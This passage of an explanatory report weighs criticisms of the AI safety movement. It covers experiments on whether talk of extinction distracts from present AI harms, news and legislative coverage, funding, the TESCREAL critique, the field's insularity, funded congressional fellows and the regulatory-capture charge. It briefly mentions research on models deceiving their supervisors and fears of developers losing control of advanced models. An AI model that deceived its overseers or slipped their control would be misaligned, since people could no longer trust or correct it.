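| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a result with a p-value below 0.05 as unlikely to be due to chance alone. By that standard, extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't significantly lower any rating of present harms.

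The second experiment gives the critics some support. Extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one chosen at random, found a slight rise. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a large drop unlikely. The simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 points, too small to support the idea that readers forget about present harms.

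In the third experiment, participants also considered present harms more likely than existential ones. Oddly, they rated the impact of the two about equally, perhaps because a ten-point scale leaves too little room to rate extinction above mass unemployment.

The experiments are strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers dismiss bias, misinformation or job losses, but they didn't test the effect of months of coverage. Ratings, like many opinion polls, also let people avoid choosing between dangers, while editors and legislators have limited space and time. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings and measure support for AI policies in some experiments, but their main test uses only the three ratings. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that talk of distant dangers doesn't "automatically" make people less aware of current ones, which leaves open the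 possibility that it distracts some institutions.

Some supporters of AI safety argue that concern about one danger from AI tends to strengthen concern about others (*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*). The 0.18-point rise in the first experiment fits this claim, but the effect in the third experiment was smaller and could easily be chance.

### What the news covers

Extinction is a minor topic in news about AI. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024.

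| Risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Harmful content | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination alone appeared in 13.0% of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. Environmental damage was the only present harm in the table that got less coverage than existential risk.

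The model sorted about 15% of the harms in a test sample into a plainly wrong category, which is not enough to explain a sevenfold gap between societal and existential risks. A bigger problem is that the count gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item inside the paper. An average over almost three years could also hide a few months in 2023 when extinction led the news.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that Swedish articles about short-term risks increased much more than those about long-term risks after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that coverage became more cautious and even alarmist. Coverage also grew so much that almost every AI topic probably got more space. Extinction could therefore have gained a larger share of the coverage without present harms losing any space.

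Politics may do more than extinction stories to determine which present harms readers hear about. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, compared American outlets by political leaning. Economic, social and environmental harms appeared in 36.7% of articles from left-wing outlets and 25.7% from right-wing outlets. Both sides covered discrimination, but often different kinds. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that rejects applicants of colour, while right-wing outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives.

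### Laws, hearings and summits

The critics' best example is the British summit of November 2023. Three of its four discussions about risks dealt with catastrophic dangers, and the fourth dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international and national processes were better suited to handling bias and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues defend the choice by comparing it to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave local air pollution to others. This defence works only if the existing processes deal with present harms.

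In the United States, present harms stayed on the political agenda despite warnings of extinction. President Biden's order on AI came five months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and it covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. President Trump later rescinded the order. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk.

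Congressional hearings followed a similar pattern. Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) covers 28 hearings from 2023. Lawmakers began the year discussing a new federal agency for AI and ended it examining specific harms in particular industries. If talk of extinction had drawn attention away from present harms, the opposite trend would have been more likely. But Chamber of Progress is an industry group and may have reason to emphasise a move away from a new regulator.

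*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Two hearings were about present harms: election deepfakes and AI's effects on journalism. The other four had broader subjects, such as principles for regulation, so it is hard to tell from their titles how much attention went to present harms and how much to extinction.

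The MIT AI Risk Initiative made the largest comparison of policy documents. It used a language model to rate about 1,000 laws, proposals and other documents, mostly from the American federal government, on how fully they cover 24 kinds of risk. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), a document needs clear references and several sentences of description to get the top score.

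| Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest documents |
|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks | Welfare and rights of AI systems |
| Failures of governance | Risks from AI systems interacting |
| Unreliable performance | Devaluation of human work and culture |
| Loss of privacy | Concentration of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

Lawmakers do neglect some harms that matter to the critics, including concentrated power and environmental damage. Talk of extinction is an unlikely explanation, because the risk of AI escaping human control isn't among the most covered topics either. Privacy and security are already established in law, which makes rules about them easier to write. The model tended to overstate coverage, and counting documents doesn't show which rules have any force. However, CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, an earlier analysis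 from a Georgetown University research centre, found that much the same topics were covered most and least.

Political attention has shifted twice since then. Policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. In April 2026, members of a House subcommittee raised both present harms and existential risk in one session. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) reports questions about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots and about AI-made pornography, along with fears of destruction. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that by September both parties were proposing laws amid fears that developers were losing control of their most advanced models. The next Congress will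 therefore be a better test than 2023 was of whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, since members now have far more reason to spend time on catastrophic risk.

### Money and people

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued in October 2023 that putting hypothetical dangers first diverts resources and legislative attention. Her organisation's funding was growing at the time. In 2021 the Ford Foundation awarded it $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it awarded $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford also increased its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Gebru and Hanna work, from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced plans to give more than $200 million for work on present harms,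 but did not say by when.

These grants are evidence that funding for AI ethics didn't fall in 2023, though they cover only a few organisations. Buolamwini could still be right, because the grants might have been larger if nobody had talked about extinction. AI ethics also probably receives a smaller share of AI philanthropy than it used to, given that AI safety may receive about $1.85 billion this year.

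The largest funder of AI safety also funds work on pandemics, malaria and farm animals. If AI safety has taken money from another cause, that cause is more likely to be one of these than AI ethics.

It is harder to tell whether skilled people have moved from AI ethics to safety research. Safety research has grown quickly since 2023, but counts of papers don't show how many of its new researchers would otherwise have worked on ethics.

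### The opposite worry

Attention to present harms could also delay action on catastrophic ones. *Nature and the machines* calls the *Nature* editorial "a serious failure of judgement" because it did not consider the consequences of being wrong. If governments ignore a real risk of extinction, they will not be able to correct the mistake after an extinction.

This is a fair criticism of the editorial, but the harm an error would cause can't alone decide how to divide attention. The same reasoning would support preparing for any imaginable catastrophe unless it includes some estimate of how probable the catastrophe is. A false alarm also does harm if it leaves people without protection from wrongful arrest or exploitation at work.

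Newsom's veto is a possible example of such a delay. He argued that a bill limited to the largest models overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be just as disruptive. But he also said the bill could burden California's AI companies and hold back innovation, and those objections would have applied even if nobody had mentioned other harms. The argument for this kind of distraction therefore has the same weakness as the original charge, because it offers a plausible cause without showing that it had an effect.

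Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could help answer this question, because one group read headlines about present harms only. The main text of their article doesn't report how those headlines affected concern about extinction.

### Work that could serve both

Some researchers think present harms and extinction risk are connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make existential risks worse, even if nobody builds an AI that escapes control. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust any news might respond badly to a pandemic. The paper leaves the size of such effects to later research, so it gives donors a reason to take present harms seriously but no way to compare work on them with other work. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan similarly argue that solving today's problems could help prevent extinction.

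Transparency rules are a promising place to start addressing both present harms and extinction risk. Gebru and colleagues rejected the pause letter but agreed with some of its recommendations, including tools for telling real media from synthetic. They also demanded that companies document their training data and model designs, and this documentation would help inspectors look for dangerous abilities.

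A more ambitious proposal is to treat human failings as the common cause of both kinds of harm. On this view, AI does damage because people build it carelessly, believe the hype, misuse it or regulate it badly, so correcting these failings would leave little need for separate work on AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues accept that this would prevent many serious risks but not that it would be enough. Several research teams could each act responsibly and still create something dangerous together. If "human failing" is broad enough to include that case, the advice becomes too vague to follow. Working out which failings matter most may also require the kind of work on takeover scenarios that the proposal was meant to replace.

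Campaigners have a practical reason to combine the two subjects. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that years of warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. They tested messages on 1,063 people and conclude that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. A campaign on those issues might win support for independent testing or stricter liability, which could also reduce catastrophic risk. It would do less for research on whether a model is deceiving its supervisors. That research has little to do with most people's jobs or relationships, and would probably still need funders who care about catastrophic risk for its own sake.

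## What do critics say about the people and money behind AI safety?

Critics say that AI safety grew out of a troubling ideology, that a small group of similar people defines it, that its donors have too much influence over governments, and that AI companies profit from talk of danger. The evidence is strongest for the charge about a small group, because the early field came largely from one social circle and a few donors still supply most of the money. The charges are mostly about how far to trust the people who call AI dangerous and who should decide what to do about it, and none of them shows that AI is safe.

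### The TESCREAL thesis

The most sweeping criticism is that AI safety belongs to an ideology with roots in eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a former longtermist, call this ideology TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds. Extropians and cosmists hope that new kinds of minds will spread through space, and singularitarians expect and welcome AI more intelligent than people. Rationalism here means a community around Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to reason better.

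Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the full argument that Gebru and Torres published under the same title in 2024. They argue that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and that the other movements in the bundle are closely tied to it and share many members. All of the movements promise a technological paradise and fear an apocalypse, and both outcomes now depend on artificial general intelligence. Gebru and Torres say eugenicist attitudes survive in the community's preoccupation with IQ and in some members' support for Charles Murray, whose work they regard as scientific racism. They also argue that billionaires who share the vision fund the attempt to build artificial general intelligence, and that calling the work "safety" helps companies avoid responsibility for harm their products already do.

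Part of Gebru and Torres's argument doesn't depend on history. Engineers normally test a product for a defined use. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do everything, so developers should build systems with well-defined purposes instead. Many AI safety researchers would agree that general-purpose systems are hard to test, but would probably conclude that testing needs more money.

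Some of the evidence about racism concerns individuals. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres describes finding a 1996 email in which Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student, made racist claims about intelligence. Bostrom apologised in 2023. David Thorstad's *Human Biodiversity* examines interest in race science among writers close to the movement. One reader of that series complained that many people had called such criticism a smear before checking it. These are reasons to distrust some people's judgement about race, but the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on that judgement.

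#### What historians say

Historians confirm part of the link that critics draw between eugenics and today's concern about human extinction. *Elites Against Extinction* (Harper, 2021) shows that British eugenicists of the 1920s and 1930s were preoccupied with the survival of the species. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane imagined that growing embryos outside the womb would save civilisation from the "greater fertility of the less desirable". The biologist Julian Huxley, who later popularised the word "transhumanism", warned that humanity would gradually destroy itself without eugenics. Harper concludes that people who study extinction should face this history, but considers it a stretch to say, as Torres had, that Bostrom's philosophy contains the ingredients of a genocide.

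Bell and Taillandier, in *Cosmos-Politanism*, trace transhumanism from the First World War to Bostrom and argue that it was never a single ideology. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal were socialists who saw the end of capitalism as a necessary step towards remaking humanity. The extropians of the 1990s wanted markets to replace nearly every public institution. Bostrom rejected both programmes and wanted states to regulate human enhancement and cooperate against existential risks. The lineage is real, despite these deep political disagreements. Bell and Taillandier do find some common features, and one is awkward for AI safety. Both socialist and liberal transhumanists gave scientific or business elites a vital role in setting humanity's priorities.

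Eugenics was also so popular that having roots in it does little to distinguish one movement from others. *From eugenics to scientific racism* lists the economist John Maynard Keynes and the newspaper now called the *Guardian* as supporters of eugenics. It also lists William Beveridge, the architect of Britain's welfare state, and few people would reject the welfare state because he supported eugenics.

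#### What effective altruists and rationalists say

*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, by the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, is the fullest reply from inside these communities. Brennan accepts that the label identifies assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will do much to determine the future. But Brennan argues that people can share assumptions without sharing a creed, just as Republicans and Democrats both accept elections and free speech. Effective altruists can worry about AI without wanting to enhance humanity or settle space. Brennan thinks Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about facts, because anyone who thought AI might cause extinction within 30 years would worry about it more than about climate change.

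The label also covers people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to halt the development of advanced AI, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it causes deaths. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres called this a family dispute between people who agree on nearly everything else, including the goal of colonising space. The philosopher Seth Lazar objected in the same article that the thesis ignores many other strands in the history of AI.

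*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares the two camps' own documents and finds that Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts human survival first, while Andreessen's manifesto is strongly individualistic. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) notes that longtermism can motivate both warnings about AI and the drive to build it.

If the same ideas lead some people to try to stop AI and others to try to accelerate it, those ideas alone can't explain why the first group puts AI safety first. Much of the reason must be how dangerous that group thinks AI is. The thesis also doesn't explain why concern has spread so widely. Many AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, and most of them have presumably never called themselves transhumanists.

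### What a belief's origin can show

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy. If a chemist dreamed of a molecule's structure, experiments would still decide whether the dream was right. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies the critics' method to the critics themselves. It traces what Gebru and Torres say about apocalyptic religion to theological and ideological debates of the early and mid-20th century, but that history doesn't refute their claims either.

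The origins of a claim do matter when we have to take someone's word for it. Most people can't check the technical arguments about AI, so they must decide how far to trust those who can. A warning is good evidence if the person giving it would probably have stayed quiet had there been no danger.

Suppose we start with a 10% chance that a danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. These invented figures show what two different people's warnings would be worth:

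| | Careful outsider | Committed campaigner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of warning us if the danger is real | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of warning us if it isn't | 30% | 80% |
| Effect of a warning on the odds | multiplies them by 3 | multiplies them by 1.125 |
| Chance of danger after the warning | 25% | 11% |

The campaigner's warning is almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. Someone who discovers that a source is biased should return to their original estimate of about 10%, not to zero. So even if every charge against the AI safety movement were true, readers would still need other evidence before concluding that AI is harmless.

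Agreement can also mislead, because twenty people who learned an argument from the same few books and friends may provide little more evidence for it than one person would. It therefore matters how varied the people who work on AI safety are, and whether they can disagree with their donors without risking their funding.

### A small group with few donors

Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, made the best-known version of this criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They called the field's most influential framework the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism, and the view that a future with more happy people is better. They argued that few people hold these beliefs together, so a small group of similar people was defining catastrophe for everyone else.

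If the definition of a catastrophe includes failing to reach a technologically advanced future, then a stable, modest civilisation that never leaves Earth might count as one. Most people probably would not call that a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to draw on more kinds of expertise and to give the public a say in which risks to accept.

Their experience before publication supports their point about donors. They later said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over the paper, including some about whether funders would stop supporting them and their institutions. Some people told them the critique was invalid because the community was already intellectually diverse. One sympathetic reader thought there had been plenty of support for writing the paper and less for its arguments. That may be so, but fear of losing a grant can discourage critics even if no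 funder would ever withdraw one. The movement's leaders, whose organisations partly defer to Coefficient Giving on priorities, have a similar reason to keep quiet.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, study how such a group built a field. They describe four ways its ideas developed and spread: online communities (including web forums and career advice), forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. A student could read about the danger on a forum, get advice on a career in preventing it, and win a prize for writing about it without meeting anyone who doubted the danger. In the podcast *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed argues that the community keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency, much of which comes from American fear that China will build powerful AI first.

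Like most new fields, AI safety first recruited through friends and enthusiasts, but unusually, it grew up largely outside universities. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, this freed researchers from academia's drawbacks but may have denied them some of its strengths. People in the field interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) in 2023 and early 2024 also named insularity among the community's mistakes, along with too little independent thought and too much support for the leading AI companies.

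#### What has changed since

People outside the dedicated safety organisations now write most of the safety papers at leading conferences, so the research is much less confined to one circle than it was. Agreement among these researchers is stronger evidence than agreement among friends, though someone can write a safety paper without ranking AI above other dangers.

Funding has broadened more slowly. Coefficient Giving is still expected to provide more than half of the known philanthropic money in 2026, and its donor Dustin Moskovitz now also helps fund the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The OpenAI Foundation and some of the largest future donors owe their wealth to AI companies, so the field could come to depend less on Moskovitz and his wife and more on the industry it is supposed to watch.

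Most of the people who rank causes within effective altruism are still men, and most are white. *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, a longtermist's reply to critics, calls it "farcical" to equate transhumanism with eugenics but accepts that the movement's gender and racial imbalance is a problem.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) examines whether AI safety research has broadened as it has grown. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety's share rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, but only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva also points out that most AI companies' safety frameworks have no threshold for racial discrimination that would force the companies to act. The two exceptions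 are Nvidia's and Cohere's.

Much of the contrast comes from how Silva sorted the papers. Each paper could belong to only one category, and Silva defined ethics to include discrimination, and safety to cover things like loss of control and catastrophic misuse. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore count as ethics almost automatically. But the sorting rule doesn't fully explain a figure as low as 8. A safety paper could easily check, for example, whether a model's safeguards wrongly refuse requests more often when they are written in African American English, and apparently almost none do.

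A broader definition would remove the contrast. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a simple one that includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Most of the 254 papers on race that Silva found would then qualify. Relabelling them would not move any money, but it might change which researchers are invited to apply for funding.

### Advisers in Washington

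In October 2023, *Politico*'s *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in key congressional offices, federal agencies and influential think tanks. The article warned that this network was pushing the fear of an AI apocalypse to the top of the agenda, which could crowd out other worries and benefit AI companies with ties to the network. Lazzaro (2023), in *Fortune*, called the influence covert.

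The ties to AI companies were real. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Its first funder, Open Philanthropy, was also an early backer of OpenAI, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in 2025.

Horizon says its purpose is to bring technical knowledge into government. It trains people, mostly with backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, and helps them find one- or two-year placements. Federal law allows it to pay fellows who work in government agencies. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told *Politico* that Horizon was a separate organisation. He said its founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows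 themselves. Levine also dismissed concerns that the funder had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows, according to *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a hostile article in the conservative magazine The New American that relays *Politico*'s reporting.

That answer addresses direct control but not selection. A funder doesn't need to instruct anyone if it supports a programme whose applicants already tend to share its concerns. But having people in the right offices doesn't guarantee a change in the law. If the aim was to make Congress focus on extinction, the effort made little progress in 2023, when hearings moved towards specific harms in particular industries.

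Private funding of government staff is also not new. *Politico* had reported in 2022 that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration. The practice may still be harmful, but this history suggests that any remedy, such as requiring offices to disclose who pays their fellows, should apply to every donor.

Conservatives later took up the complaint. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, and links its fellows to support for limits on chip exports to China. Many national security hawks want those limits too, so it is hard to tell how much difference the fellows made. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, makes almost the opposite complaint, arguing that many effective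 altruist institutions avoid funding public campaigns for a pause because they don't want to lose influence with AI companies.

#### Election spending

Since then, both sides have started spending openly on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules on AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards on AI.

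These are early commitments and single gifts, so they don't show which side spent more by election day. But they suggest that the 2023 picture of one network with unmatched access is out of date. AI safety's donors now face opponents with at least comparable wealth, and part of the money for safety comes from an AI company.

### Does talk of danger help AI companies?

A company that says its technology could end the world also implies that the technology is powerful, which may impress customers and investors. About a quarter of Americans see such warnings as marketing.

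Other critics think the aim is to shut out competitors. They call this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who called the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement "openly regulatory interference". Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, told *Politico* that a licensing regime would entrench existing monopolies because only some companies could cope with it.

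Fixed costs explain how this could work. Suppose a licence requires $20 million a year of testing, security and legal work. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on the licence, while a rival with $40 million would spend half.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in November 2026 that would require risk assessments and outside testing at the leading AI developers and let the government block risky training. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Most start-ups would escape the plan's costs because it is aimed at the leading developers, which weakens the charge. But a challenger could face those costs just as it was catching up, with less money than Anthropic to pay them. Whether the plan favours Anthropic depends on details such as where the threshold for coverage is set and who pays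 for the tests. Sacks is a venture capitalist with interests of his own, but they don't show whether his charge is right.

The industry's lobbying is evidence against the idea that the largest companies want strict rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the California bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Anthropic asked for changes, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. If such rules reliably protected the leading companies, more of them would probably have supported the bill.

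The same episode gives cynics some support, though. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate that the government should license the most capable models, and the next year OpenAI opposed a milder bill. Executives risk little by calling for regulation when no particular law is about to pass. Their general warnings are therefore weak evidence of danger, like the campaigner's in the earlier example, but their support for a specific rule that would restrict their own company is better evidence.

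Warnings deserve more weight when the speaker gives something up to make them. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back the shares. The marketing theory doesn't explain why someone would accept such a loss to stay free to criticise the company.

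Resignations are also limited evidence. Worried employees are more likely to leave and speak out than contented ones, so the public hears from an unrepresentative group. Some of those who leave also come from the rationalist and effective altruist circles, whose members Cremer and Kemp thought were too alike, so their warnings are sincere but not fully independent. Hinton's warning is more independent because he built his career in academic computer science. People who stay in the field also have a financial interest, because safety research can now pay so well.

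Anthropic attracts suspicion from both critics and supporters of AI safety because it warns about advanced AI while building it. Torres calls it "essentially" an effective altruist company. Brennan told Religion News Service about friends who work there and care deeply about the world going well, and about others who see the company as part of the problem. So some of the harshest critics of AI companies are people who put AI safety first. They can believe Anthropic's staff are sincere and still think the company is making a catastrophe more likely.
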